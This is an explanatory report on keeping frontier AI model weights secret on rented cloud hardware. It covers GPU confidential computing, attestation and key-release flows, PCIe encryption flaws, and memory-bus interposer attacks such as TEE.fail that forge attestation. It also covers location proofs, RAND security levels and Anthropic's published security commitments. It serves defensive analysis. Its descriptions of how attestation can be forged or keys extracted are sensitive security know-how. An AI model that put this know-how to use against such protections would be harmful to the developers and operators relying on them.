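TDISP is a standard for attaching a device to a confidential VM. The CPU's trusted software first uses SPDM to check the device's identity and firmware, and passes the evidence to the VM. If the VM accepts the device, the IOMMU allows it to use the VM's private memory. Circuits in the CPU and the device encrypt the PCIe traffic between them using the Integrity and Data Encryption (IDE) standard, so software no longer has to encrypt each piece of data and copy it through shared memory.

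Gu and colleagues expect Trusted I/O to improve security as well as speed, because programmers won't have to decide which data to encrypt and so can't overlook any. But it also requires the tenant to trust the device more. A compromised GPU can currently reach only the memory that the VM shares with it. With Trusted I/O, it could also reach the VM's private memory, so a flaw in the GPU's firmware might expose the rest of the VM's secrets.

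Trusted I/O wasn't ready for general use in the first half of 2026. Linux gained its first support for PCIe link encryption and device authentication in version 6.19, released in February. Gu and colleagues learned from NVIDIA's release notes that Hopper and Blackwell still used only staging buffers. Yin and Wang, writing in May, still described TDISP as a future improvement.

#### Flaws in PCIe link encryption

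Four Intel employees discovered three flaws in the IDE standard, according to The Hacker News (2025). The flaws are in the specification itself, so a device can follow it correctly and still be vulnerable.

| Flaw | What can go wrong, according to CERT/CC |
|---|---|
| CVE-2025-9612 | An attacker reorders traffic, and the receiver processes out-of-date data |
| CVE-2025-9613 | An attacker inserts a packet with a matching label after a request has timed out, and the receiver accepts the wrong data |
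| CVE-2025-9614 | The receiver uses old packets that remain after a connection is reset or changes its keys |

All three flaws let an attacker interfere with data but not decrypt it. The attacker might corrupt a model's weights or make the software malfunction, but wouldn't directly obtain a copy of the model. The attacker also needs access to the PCIe link, though an operator's staff could have that.

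AMD's *PCIe Specification Issues* rates the severity of CVE-2025-9612 at 1.8 out of 10 (low), while INCIBE's *CVE-2025-9612* (2025) rates it at 5.1 (medium). The two scores are based on different versions of the scoring system, which may explain part of the difference. PCI-SIG, the industry group that maintains the PCIe standard, has drafted a change to address the reordering problem.

These flaws shouldn't affect current GPU-CC, because it encrypts data in software before the data reaches the link. They will matter once tenants use Trusted I/O, and tenants will then need to check that both the CPU and the GPU have the fixes.

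### Availability and use

NVIDIA lists GPU-CC support for Hopper GPUs and three Blackwell products: the RTX PRO 6000 and the eight-GPU HGX B200 and B300 servers. A tenant that wants GPU-CC on a full rack needs Vera Rubin, and much of the installed hardware is older.

A tenant also needs an operator that offers confidential computing on its GPUs. Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that AWS, Google and Microsoft all have confidential computing products, but their GPU support differs. By 2025, Microsoft and Google were renting out confidential VMs with a single H100 attached. One H100 has enough memory for a medium-sized model but not for a leading developer's largest models.

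It is unclear how many tenants serve models this way. Jain and colleagues believe that most don't, and they blame the overhead. This is plausible because, even with tuned software, the cost adds up for a large customer. For example, a 3% loss on Anthropic's $10 billion contract with Volta would be worth about $300 million over six years.

Meta uses confidential computing to process WhatsApp messages with AI, and Google uses it for some AI features on its own TPU accelerators. Both systems mainly protect users' data. In each case, the company running the service also owns the model, so neither system is evidence that a tenant can keep its weights secret from an operator.

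#### Accelerators without native support

Researchers have studied confidential computing on other accelerators, including Graphcore's IPU, but GPU-CC works only on NVIDIA's chips. For accelerators without confidential computing, Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe a method they call bridging. The CPU or hypervisor ensures that only the protected program can use the accelerator, or the tenant treats the entire VM, including the accelerator, as the protected environment.

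Bridging leaves data unencrypted on its way to the accelerator, so someone could still record it from the link. Pattern Labs and Anthropic say the method isn't completely secure. The accelerator also needs its own protections, such as disabled debugging features and isolated memory. If the hypervisor controls access to the accelerator, the tenant has to trust the hypervisor as well.

GPU-CC could protect only the copies of a developer's weights that are on suitable NVIDIA hardware. Anthropic, for example, uses four families of chip, and it would need different protections for copies on Amazon's Trainium or Google's TPUs.

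## Attestation of hardware the tenant does not hold

GPU-CC protects the weights only if it is enabled on a genuine chip and the machine is running the software the tenant chose. The tenant can't enter the data centre to check, and it doesn't want to rely on the operator's word. It can instead encrypt the weights before they leave its own machines and withhold the key until the remote machine sends satisfactory evidence that it meets these conditions. A machine that fails the check doesn't receive the key, so it can't decrypt the weights.

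### How a chip proves its state

As a protected machine starts, it measures its software by computing hashes, which are short fingerprints that change if even one bit of the software changes. The chip signs the list of hashes with a private key that is supposed never to leave the chip. A verifier, a program the tenant trusts, then checks the signature and compares the hashes with approved reference values.

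Gu and colleagues traced the signature on NVIDIA's GPUs to a secret that NVIDIA burns into each chip during manufacture. At start-up the GPU mixes this secret with measurements of its firmware to produce an attestation key, so different firmware should produce a different key. Five certificates connect the key to NVIDIA. The verifier uses its own copy of the last certificate because a compromised driver might supply a false one. It also checks with an NVIDIA service whether any of the certificates have been revoked.

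The GPU's report contains 64 measurement records. NVIDIA publishes signed files with the expected values for each version of the driver and firmware, and a single mismatch is enough for the GPU to fail. A match shows that the GPU is in a state NVIDIA approved. It is less clear what each value covers. One developer studying Hopper had to ask on NVIDIA's forum: *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*

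The CPU produces a separate report about the confidential VM. *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) explains that Intel's TDX measures the VM's initial contents and can add measurements of software that loads later. AMD's SEV-SNP measures the VM only at launch. Intel's reports ultimately depend on a provisioning certification key, a processor-specific key certified by Intel. Anyone who obtained this key could make false reports look genuine.

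### One key release, step by step

NVIDIA's guidance for running one company's model on another's machines is part of a reference design, last updated in June 2026. It is meant for developers whose customers want to run the model in environments the customers control, such as their own data centres, but a tenant on rented servers faces much the same problem. NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* describes a release roughly like this:

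1. The model provider builds and signs an image of the VM and encrypts the weights. It puts the key in a key-management service, along with a policy that sets the conditions for releasing it.
2. The operator prepares the host, puts the GPU in confidential mode and starts a VM from the provider's image.
3. The verifier sends the VM a nonce, a fresh number for this one check. Software in the VM collects evidence from the CPU and GPU, adds the VM's own measurements and ties everything to the nonce.
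4. The verifier compares the evidence with the reference values and the policy. It refuses if the evidence is old, the firmware or VM contents are unexpected, a security feature is off, a certificate has been revoked or the GPU is in an unapproved state.
5. The key broker, the part of the service that hands out keys, confirms who is asking and what the verifier found. It then sends the key into the VM over a secure channel.
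6. The VM decrypts the weights in protected memory and starts accepting requests.

The nonce stops an attacker from saving valid evidence and sending it again later, but not from passing the verifier's request to a genuine machine and forwarding the evidence it returns. To prevent that, the evidence also has to identify the VM's end of the secure channel, so that only the machine that produced the evidence can decrypt the message containing the key.

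The design puts the key in an on-premises key service. For a provider that distrusts the operator, the premises should be its own.

NVIDIA has tested the design on fairly modest hardware. Its *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template* lists a Dell server with two AMD processors and eight RTX PRO 6000 cards, with one card assigned to each VM. One 96 GB card can't hold a trillion-parameter model. In the commercially supported version, products from the security company Fortanix check the evidence and release the keys, though NVIDIA's *Reference Implementations* allows for other suppliers. The steps would be much the same for a large model, but the verifier would have to check every GPU and, ideally, the links between them.

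### Who still has to be trusted

The tenant must trust that Intel or AMD designed the CPU correctly and protected the keys behind its certificates. It must trust NVIDIA to have done the same for the GPU, and it also depends on NVIDIA for the services that supply reference values and report revoked certificates. If NVIDIA's signing keys leaked, an attacker could certify a fake GPU, and the tenant would have no independent way to find out.

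A tenant can run the verifier itself or use a hosted one. Intel offers a service that checks the CPU's report, forwards the GPU's evidence to NVIDIA's verification service and returns NVIDIA's signed result. This saves the tenant a lot of difficult work, but a tenant that relies on the result also has to trust that both services ran the checks properly.

Whoever sets the reference values decides what passes, and that can easily be the wrong party. In the VM design, NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* gives this job to the key-release authority. NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* describes a second version for Kubernetes, software that runs containers across many machines, in which the confidential computing supplier and the platform operator register the values. The check would lose its purpose if the operator could approve its own altered software. A model provider using this version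 should at least review every value before its key service accepts it, and preferably build the VM image and calculate the hashes itself.

### What attestation doesn't show

A successful check shows that a chip with a valid key reported particular firmware, settings and a VM image, but not that the software is safe. A serving program with a serious bug still has a stable hash, so it can pass the check. NVIDIA's threat model explicitly excludes vulnerable inference code, and the tenant has to find those bugs by other means.

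Some inputs may also escape measurement. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a forum post by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual, describes an attack called BadAML. A host normally gives each VM a set of tables describing its hardware, which can contain small programs that the VM's operating system runs. A malicious host can use these programs to read and change the VM's private memory. The security company Edgeless Systems reproduced the attack on a server with SEV-SNP. The attack didn't change the VM's image, so the image's hash wouldn't reveal it. Intel's TDX can measure the tables if the operator configures it correctly, but the verifier then needs reference values for them.

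The evidence also doesn't cover everything around the VM. On the B300 server that Yin and Wang tested, for instance, it didn't include how the operator's switches routed traffic.

The reports' biggest omission is the machine's location. They certify what code is running, but Rezabek and colleagues point out that a server in a guarded data centre and one in a private workshop can produce equally good evidence. According to the Ritual engineer, the same is true of Google's confidential VMs, because Google publishes their firmware and anyone who runs it on their own Intel server gets a report that looks as if it came from Google's cloud.

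Location matters because a person who can touch a machine can do things its designers never tried to prevent.

### The memory-bus attacks of 2025

In autumn 2025, researchers published three attacks on the connection between a server's CPU and its main memory. All three use an interposer, a small circuit board that fits between a memory module and its slot. They target trusted execution environments (TEEs), a category that includes confidential VMs and Intel's older SGX, which protects individual programs.

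| | Battering RAM | WireTap | TEE.fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protection attacked | SGX and SEV-SNP | SGX | SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP |
| Memory | DDR4 | DDR4 | DDR5 |
| Method | Redirects memory traffic | Records memory traffic | Records memory traffic |
| Cost of equipment | Under €50 | Under $1,000 | Under $1,000 |
| What the attackers obtained | The ability to corrupt or replay encrypted memory, and sensitive data | An SGX attestation key | Intel's provisioning certification key, and signing keys from inside an AMD confidential VM |

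KU Leuven, whose researchers developed Battering RAM with the University of Birmingham, puts its cost at less than 50 euros. The interposer behaves normally while the server starts, so it passes the start-up checks. It then redirects protected addresses to memory the attacker controls (The Hacker News, 2025).

WireTap and TEE.fail are passive attacks. They work because these CPUs always encrypt the same data at the same address in the same way, so an attacker who knows what some encrypted values look like can recognize them when they appear again. SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion* reports that WireTap extracted its key within 45 minutes.

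This method suits encryption keys much better than weights. While a program is signing something, it may repeatedly look up values in a small table, so the attacker has only a few possibilities to tell apart. The CPU encrypts memory in blocks of 16 bytes. If each weight occupies one byte, a block of weights can in principle take

$$256^{16} = 2^{128} \approx 3.4 \times 10^{38}$$

different values. Real weights are less varied than that, but an attacker still couldn't build a useful dictionary of them. The danger is that a stolen key gives access to the weights.

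#### What TEE.fail required

TEE.fail matters most for current GPU servers because they generally use DDR5. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) say in *TEE.fail* that earlier work put the cost of a setup for this kind of attack at around $170,000. They built theirs from second-hand parts, including an outdated logic analyser (a device that records digital signals), using tweezers and a simple soldering iron.

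The attacker needs both physical access and control of the host's operating system. Intel requires at least eight memory modules, which together have 16 channels, and the interposer could observe only one channel. Chuang and colleagues therefore modified the operating system to place the data they wanted on that channel. An operator already has both, which an outsider would find hard to get.

Estimates of the attack's duration range from three minutes, in a report quoted in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025), to about 15 minutes, according to the Ritual engineer. Neither figure is likely to include building the equipment or preparing the host, but a technician doing routine maintenance could easily spend 15 minutes with a server.

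Chuang and colleagues extracted the provisioning certification key from a fully updated Intel machine that Intel's system still classed as trustworthy. With that key, they could sign reports for confidential VMs that didn't exist. According to the Ritual engineer, one forged report contained nonsensical measurements and still passed at Intel's highest trust level.

Researchers extracted signing keys from OpenSSL while it ran inside a confidential VM on AMD's Zen 5 processors. These processors can hide a VM's encrypted memory from the hypervisor, but not from a device on the memory bus. A tenant's VM could hold similar secrets.

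#### What it showed about GPU-CC

SecurityWeek and other outlets reported that TEE.fail could compromise NVIDIA's GPU Confidential Computing. Chuang and colleagues presented the attestation of a GPU in a different computer as if it were their own. They didn't extract a key from a GPU or get past its firewall.

This worked because the GPU's report, though good evidence about the GPU, is weak evidence about the machine using it. The verifier normally relies on software in the confidential VM to link the GPU to the machine, and on the CPU's report to show that the VM is genuine. Once the researchers could forge the CPU's report, they could complete the evidence with a real report from someone else's GPU. They used this against two applications built with dstack, a tool from Phala for running containers in confidential VMs. Both applications, one of which was an interface for a language model,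 passed NVIDIA's attestation while running without protection.

A tenant's key broker that accepted the evidence used in the demonstration would send its key to an unprotected machine, whose operator could read the key and decrypt the whole model. The demonstration itself didn't involve stealing weights.

### How the chip makers replied

Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) says the research doesn't change Intel's earlier position that physical attacks of this type are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no mitigation. Both replies are consistent with what the companies had promised, since they designed the memory encryption for a data centre whose owner keeps attackers away from the hardware.

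NVIDIA's documents disagree about physical attacks. Nertney and Mandakolathur want GPU-CC to withstand interposers, but NVIDIA itself can counter only those on PCIe. It relies on Intel and AMD to counter those on main memory, and neither offers that protection.

A fix for existing machines looks unlikely. Chuang and colleagues report that, in Intel's view, no microcode update (a change to the CPU's built-in instructions) can fix the memory encryption. The WireTap researchers suggested encrypting the same data differently each time and using faster memory buses, among other changes, according to SecurityWeek. Most of these changes would require new hardware. Intel's older SGX chips for personal computers had stronger encryption, but it covered at most 512 MB of memory. Intel gave it up to protect as much as a terabyte.

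#### A key theft without touching the machine

Attacks on attestation don't always require physical access. In May 2026, *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* described a software-only attack on AMD's EPYC Milan, a server processor from 2021. The attack exploited flaws in the chip's security processor and in the circuit that controls access to its fuses, and extracted the root seed from which the chip derives its attestation keys.

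Someone with this seed could presumably sign reports that claim any firmware version, including a fully patched one. If the seed is permanently fixed, later updates can't restore trust in the chip. Milan is two generations old, and the result doesn't show that newer AMD processors have the same flaws. A tenant can reasonably refuse to release keys to any Milan machine.

### When the operator has the machine

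NVIDIA describes theft of the weights by the infrastructure owner as the biggest risk for model providers, and presents attestation as a way to avoid having to trust the host's software. But the infrastructure owner also has physical access to the hardware, and is therefore best placed to carry out the attacks that NVIDIA's threat model excludes.

Attestation still makes theft by the operator considerably harder. A single administrator who might otherwise be able to copy the weights from a desk with the right login has to get hold of equipment, enter the building, open a running server and change its system software without a colleague noticing. The Ritual engineer expects this to be difficult at the largest clouds, which have guards, biometric locks and constant surveillance. The post also quotes Dionna Glaze, who worked on Google's confidential VMs and considers removing the host from the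 trust boundary a bad goal. Glaze sees the technology as a way to make forced disclosure of customers' data too expensive.

These obstacles matter less if a company's management is behind the theft, because management can authorize the maintenance visit and switch off the camera. The main deterrent is the damage to the business if anyone found out. That deterrent is strong for a company with millions of customers, and probably weaker for a start-up with a single large contract.

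An attacker with an extracted key also doesn't have to tamper with the server that is meant to hold the weights. A verifier that accepts any genuine, up-to-date Intel processor will accept a report signed with a key taken from a processor bought second-hand and opened in a workshop. The operator is well placed to substitute an impostor machine, because it controls the tenant's network connections and chooses which machine runs the tenant's VM. Good physical security at the data centre doesn't prevent this, but extra evidence about which machine is answering, and where it is, can make it much harder.

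### Proving where a machine is

Rezabek and colleagues propose combining the CPU's report with evidence from a trusted platform module (TPM), a security chip that records how the server started. The cloud provider certifies the TPM, and the CPU's maker certifies the CPU. Software inside the VM collects both reports, and the verifier checks that their measurements match. If they do, both reports should come from the same physical machine, in one of that provider's data centres. This would stop an attacker from combining valid reports from different computers.

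The researchers built a version on Google Cloud servers with TDX. Their method doesn't yet work with AMD's SEV-SNP, which lacks the running measurements it needs. They also trust the data centre, arguing that a provider that tampered with a server would lose more in reputation and future revenue than it could gain. That assumption is plausible for most customers' data but less so for a leading developer's weights, which may be worth billions of dollars to a competitor, and some of the largest cloud providers are competitors.

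Proof of location therefore helps against an outsider who imitates the operator's machines, and against a small reseller that falsely claims to use a large cloud. It gives little protection if the large cloud is the attacker, because the cloud certifies the TPMs.

Other schemes differ mainly in who vouches for the machine:

| Scheme | Who vouches for the machine | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Azure's attestation | Microsoft | Customers can't match the published source code to the running software |
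| Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsement | The operator, by signing an identifier of the CPU | Tools not yet released when the Ritual engineer wrote; no AMD equivalent |
| Proof of Cloud alliance | People who inspect the machine | Somebody has to check every CPU |

*Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* describes three schemes. Intel's helps with recovery from a theft because resetting the CPU gives it a new identifier, which invalidates earlier endorsements. The alliance's use of human witnesses is laborious, but it is the only one of the three that doesn't depend on the operator's own signature.

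A stricter approach, which Chuang and colleagues also discuss, is to approve individual processors. The tenant lists the CPUs it knows to be in a secure place, and its key broker refuses all others. A key from a second-hand server would then be useless, because that processor isn't on the list. An attacker would have to extract a key from a listed machine, which the data centre's locks and cameras help protect.

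It seems practical for a developer that rents whole buildings for years to have its staff record the identity of every CPU and GPU during installation, perhaps with an independent inspector present, and investigate whenever the operator replaces one. A tenant that rents VMs by the hour can't easily do this, because it gets whichever machine is free.

The companies affected by TEE.fail and WireTap seem to have drawn a similar conclusion. Several blockchain networks had let anyone with valid attestation join. According to the Ritual engineer, every network that published a response either already had additional admission controls or added them afterwards.

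### The Weight Custody Manifest

In September 2026, the confidential computing company OPAQUE released the Weight Custody Manifest, an open standard specifically for model weights. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes it as a way for a developer to decide when and where others may decrypt its weights. The developer signs a set of conditions, and the weights stay encrypted until the receiving machine proves that it meets them.

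The exchange closely resembles the one in NVIDIA's design, and the evidence includes a key for encrypting the reply so that a machine in the middle can't read it. The standard mainly adds a common format, which could save a developer from negotiating a new arrangement with each operator.

The developer can also withdraw access later if conditions change. This should stop new copies of the model from starting, but its effect on a copy that is already running is less clear, since the machine running it has the unencrypted weights in memory. The standard can't enforce a rule about location by itself, because ordinary attestation doesn't reveal where a machine is. A developer that wants its weights to stay in one country also needs one of the location proofs.

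OPAQUE says it has run the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on AMD and Intel servers at Microsoft and Google. The public demonstration, however, runs the broker and the protected program in one ordinary Python process, with synthetic evidence and a placeholder key. All 91 cases in the accompanying test suite pass, but they use synthetic certificates and skip the cryptographic checks on GPU evidence. Anyone can run the tests to confirm that the protocol's logic works as written. A developer would still have to test the protocol on the hardware they planned to use.

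The standard has the same weakness as every other form of attestation discussed here. As Pogorelec notes, a verifier can't tell from a valid signature whether the key is still inside its chip or an attacker has extracted it. OPAQUE refers readers to the research on physical attacks and doesn't claim to have solved the problem.

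## Why a tenant cannot assume the hardware is trustworthy

Even with a valid attestation report, a tenant has to decide how far it trusts the people who hold the machine. Most cloud customers rely on a reputable operator, and for ordinary data this usually works well. The argument against doing the same with valuable weights has four premises:

1. Weights are readable where a chip computes with them.
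2. Components outside the tenant's control can reach the readable weights, or could if isolation failed.
3. Some party with access to those components may have the motive and the means to copy the weights.
4. The tenant could not reliably detect the copying or rule it out.

If all of these hold, the tenant has no good grounds for treating the hardware as safe by default. Its reasonable options are to verify the hardware, reduce what the hardware could expose, or accept the remaining risk and state which attackers it doesn't expect to stop.

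A tenant cannot assume the hardware is trustworthy even if the operator is honest and competent, because such an operator can still lose an administrator's password or employ someone who takes a bribe. Anthropic requires a second employee to approve requests for access to its weights, which is a sensible precaution even if every employee is honest.

### Readable weights within reach

GPU-CC greatly reduces the number of parties that can read the weights, but a failure of its firewall or of the tenant's VM could still expose the whole model.

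Weights lose commercial value quickly because a leading developer may replace its best model within months. This does little to protect against an attacker who can copy a terabyte in minutes, or one who wants a dangerous ability that the model will still have after newer models surpass it.

The published attacks have limits that give good reason to doubt that a stranger on the same cloud could steal a leading developer's model. The largest model that Zhu and colleagues recovered from PCIe traffic had 15 million parameters, and their graphics cards are now very old by the standards of AI hardware. TEE.fail needed physical access to a server. Nobody has demonstrated one customer's GPU reading another's memory over NVLink, and a tenant that rents whole servers avoids most attacks by co-tenants.

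An old GPU or a small model is a much weaker reason to dismiss the operator's access. Without confidential computing, that access comes from the way the machine works, regardless of the GPU's age or the model's size.

A tenant cannot assume the hardware is trustworthy, mostly because the people who administer it ordinarily have access that lets them reach the weights. Attacks matter more once the tenant turns on confidential computing, because an administrator then needs a flaw, a stolen key or physical access to get at the weights.

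### Who might want the weights

Large operators have strong reasons not to steal model weights. They have signed contracts, and a theft could drive away customers worth far more than one model. Some have also invested in the developers they host, so a theft would damage their own investment.

In *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, a November 2025 forum discussion, Habryka considered whether an operator's management might steal a tenant's model weights. Habryka guessed that there was about a 50% chance that Google, Amazon or Microsoft had a corporate espionage team capable of such a theft, and about a 6% chance that one of them would consider an attempt worth the risk within a year.

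Habryka illustrated the motive with an imagined company whose share price depends 30% on having the best model. Suppose that stealing a rival's weights makes this 10 percentage points more likely. The expected gain, as a share of the company's value, is

$$0.30 \times 0.10 = 0.03.$$

If there is a 10% chance of getting caught, the theft breaks even when the penalty is

$$\frac{0.03}{0.10} = 0.30,$$

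or 30% of the company's value. A smaller penalty would make the theft profitable on average.

The entrepreneur Max Hodak disagreed with Habryka on Twitter. He argued that the theft would almost certainly be a felony, that executives could go to prison, and that Microsoft would suffer permanent damage. He put the chance that Microsoft had a team attacking its own American customers at about zero. Habryka replied that Volkswagen's managers had committed fraud over diesel emissions with less to gain.

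Hodak is probably right that the calculation understates the deterrent, since executives fear prison as well as a fall in the share price. The calculation is more useful for showing how much deterrence depends on detection. If the chance of getting caught rose from 10% to 50%, a penalty of only 6% of the company's value would cancel the expected gain. Logs, audits and attestation can therefore deter managers even if they could get around these measures with enough effort.

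Contracts and shareholdings also do little to restrain an individual employee or an intruder. A technician who sells a copy of the weights doesn't bear the company's losses, and a criminal using an administrator's stolen login has no reputation with customers to protect. A state could bribe or threaten an operator's staff even when its management has strong reasons to keep the weights safe.

There is good evidence that competitors want the capabilities of leading models. According to Digital Watch's *Anthropic uncovers large-scale AI model theft operations*, Anthropic found that three AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. The companies imitated Claude without stealing its weights, but this shows that rivals were willing to break rules on a large scale to get some of the benefits of having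 the weights.

rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary on the report of that name, summarizes why Anthropic expects model weights to become harder to protect. Stricter customer checks and defences against imitation make it harder to misuse a model through its normal interface, which may make stealing the weights relatively more attractive. Anthropic is also adding computing capacity from providers whose security varies in maturity.

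### What the tenant would notice

A tenant has some ways to detect theft. Anthropic limits how fast data can leave sensitive environments, which makes copying several terabytes slower and easier to spot. In 2024, it also planned to set traps for intruders, including fake model weights (Anthropic, 2026).

Both measures work best against an attacker who uses systems the tenant can monitor. An attacker who copies a GPU's memory while it serves Claude already knows the weights are real, and one who sends the copy out through the operator's management network or DPU may avoid the tenant's traffic limits.

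A tenant that combines attestation with GPU-CC and its own inspections has quite strong evidence about its hardware. The tenant's main remaining concerns are undiscovered flaws, physical attacks, and the manufacturers' signing keys.

But many tenants can't get all of this on the machines they use. Without it, they have to rely mostly on documents from the operator to rule out copying by the operator's staff.

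One could object that this argument would also rule out trusting chip makers. Verification depends on NVIDIA and on Intel or AMD, and a tenant can't fully check those companies, including their manufacturing. If a tenant may trust a chip maker without proof, the objection goes, it may also trust a cloud company without proof.

A tenant can reasonably trust a chip maker with less direct evidence than it needs to trust the operator. The chip maker sells the same product to thousands of customers and normally has no daily access to a particular tenant's servers, while the operator has constant access. Some risk from the chip maker remains, and the tenant can accept it openly because no supplier can remove it completely.

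### Easier targets and the record of incidents

A thief may be able to steal model weights through a developer's employees, contractors or software, without attacking the hardware. Stolen passwords or access tokens are often enough. CyberScoop reports that affiliates of the ShinyHunters crime group took 2,100 cloud access tokens from 40 corporate customers in 34 hours. An attacker with the right token could enter a tenant's cloud account without attacking the operator's hypervisor.

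Anthropic had a breach of this general kind in 2026, when contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a platform flaw to obtain an API key, a credential that lets software use a model. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the access lasted several weeks and included Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, for about two of them. Nobody took any weights. Anthropic learned of the problem from an outside tip in April and contained it within 90 minutes.

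This argument is a good reason to fix the easier routes first, but it doesn't show that the hardware is trustworthy. A developer whose weight storage can be opened with a single stolen laptop should fix that before it pays to inspect motherboards. Once the easier routes are closed, though, a capable attacker has more reason to try the operator's systems, where controls on the developer's staff may have no effect. Two-person approval, for instance, restricts employees who request the weights through the developer's systems, but it doesn't restrict a hypervisor that can already read them.

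None of the incidents above, including the attacks on management controllers that CISA confirmed, is known to have involved the theft of served weights through rented hardware. If ordinary criminals could easily steal served models, some would probably offer them for sale or publish them, and developers would have a strong reason to investigate. A tenant that knows of no public case therefore has some evidence against easy, widespread theft, but should conclude no more than that.

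It is much weaker evidence against careful theft by a state or a competitor. Such a thief would probably use the model privately, and might pass off any resemblance in a later product as imitation. The victim might never discover the copying, or might have legal and commercial reasons to keep quiet. Anthropic needed an outside tip to find the contractors' breach, even though it was running the model itself. Copying on the operator's side could be harder to detect.

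### RAND's security levels

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues for the American research organization RAND, examines which attackers a developer should plan for. According to a summary of the same title by the security company Irregular, then called Pattern Labs, the report identifies 38 distinct ways to attack weights, estimates how feasible each would be for attackers ranging from opportunistic criminals to well-funded states, and defines five security levels.

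The last column of the table gives illustrations for rented hardware, which are not RAND's own.

| Level | Attackers it should probably stop | Possible example on rented hardware |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Someone who tries a default password on an exposed management controller |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy opportunities | A criminal who uses a published container escape on an unpatched host |
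| SL3 | Cybercrime groups and insiders | A technician who copies memory without authorization |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | An intelligence agency with an undisclosed hypervisor flaw |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | An agency that combines recruited staff, unknown flaws and altered hardware |

A large cloud company is hard to place on this scale because it has both an insider's access to the machines and some of the world's best security engineers. A theft ordered by its management could be far harder to stop than one by a lone technician. A tenant therefore has to consider an attacker's access as well as its budget and skill.

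Confidential computing is a large part of reaching SL4 and SL5. Those levels also cover physical attacks, so a tenant would need to control physical security or have very good evidence about it.

Experts broadly agree that nobody has reached the highest level of security. *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), an unofficial summary of Anthropic's reasons for revising its safety policy, reports that RAND considers robust protection against states "currently not possible" without help from national security agencies. A former member of Anthropic's security team made a similar assessment in a talk called *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, but called the problem quite solvable.

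RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) extends the framework to the research knowledge behind models, identifying 44 ways to attack it and defining another five levels. This knowledge is harder to contain than weights because it can leak through a conversation or a glimpse of a screen. RAND writes that weights "can be centralized and secured". That description fits the developer's master copy much better than a served model, which may have hundreds of copies in other companies' buildings.

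### What developers promise

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that every developer policy it examined commits to protecting weights from increasingly sophisticated thieves once a model reaches certain levels of dangerous ability. Such a commitment is useful to outsiders only if they can tell which attackers it covers, and whether those include the operator's staff.

Anthropic has published unusually specific commitments. Its ASL-3 standard (the initials stand for AI Safety Level) took effect in May 2025 with Claude Opus 4, as Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in force at the time, required the company to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". It sorted attackers like this:

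| In scope | Out of scope |
|---|---|
| Hacktivists, criminal groups and terrorist organizations | States that specifically target Anthropic, for example with new attack methods |
| Corporate espionage teams | About ten non-state groups with state-level resources and the ability to develop attacks on unknown flaws |
| Employees without access to systems that process weights | "Sophisticated insiders", who have such access or can request it |
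| States using broad, untargeted methods | Insiders working for a state |

Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report kept roughly the same division and acknowledged that stopping the excluded attackers would take more investment than Anthropic had made so far. It listed ten notable controls, including hardware security keys, approved devices and hourly logins for privileged accounts. These mainly restrict Anthropic's own staff, accounts and networks. None is specifically aimed at someone who controls the operator's hypervisor or opens a server, though Anthropic says it considers physical attacks, and it may well have unpublished measures.

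By August, Anthropic was saying that no frontier developer, including itself, could withstand sophisticated insiders and states using chains of previously unknown flaws, according to rud.is. The published list still had ten controls, and Anthropic had redacted caveats about six of them without saying which.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) recommends industry-wide security roughly in line with SL4 for models that could replace rare experts in developing new chemical or biological weapons, or could dramatically accelerate AI research. Anthropic doesn't commit to meeting this standard on its own. It argues that if a careful developer paused while less careful ones continued, the careful one would fall behind, which might leave the world less safe.

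For models that can automate research, the policy also recommends that developers bound by a credible safety regime not be required to treat one another as threats to their weights. This could matter a great deal on rented hardware, because Google and Microsoft host Anthropic's models and also develop their own. Such a regime might reduce the danger from a competitor's management, but it wouldn't remove the danger from a bribed employee or a stolen login.

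In October 2026, Anthropic added goals for data-centre physical security and platform security because it was building more of its own sites and using more bare-metal servers. It aims to complete a strong majority of a wider list of security improvements by July 2027.

The company had also built prototype environments to find out how much extreme security would reduce productivity. It concentrated on running workloads and left matching physical controls for later. It plans to deploy inference systems in isolated environments soon, but cautions that it can't promise a specific level of protection against future attackers.

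### The dispute over Anthropic's cloud providers

A tenant that openly accepts a risk has to define it clearly enough for others to know what it has accepted. In November 2025, Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, argued that Anthropic hadn't clearly defined what risk it accepted from its cloud providers' staff and was probably breaking its own policy.

Habryka's argument began with the promise to withstand corporate espionage teams, which on an ordinary reading include those at Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Claude was available in many of these companies' cloud regions, so its weights were presumably in many ordinary data centres. An espionage team backed by a senior executive could alter access logs, or redirect a new copy of the model to a different machine. The team would then have nearly unlimited physical access, and Habryka believed it could extract the weights without much difficulty.

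Habryka also pointed to the whitepaper by Pattern Labs and Anthropic. Most of its recommendations weren't standard practice in data centres, which suggested that Anthropic's providers didn't fully follow them either. This is indirect evidence, since a large customer can negotiate special arrangements.

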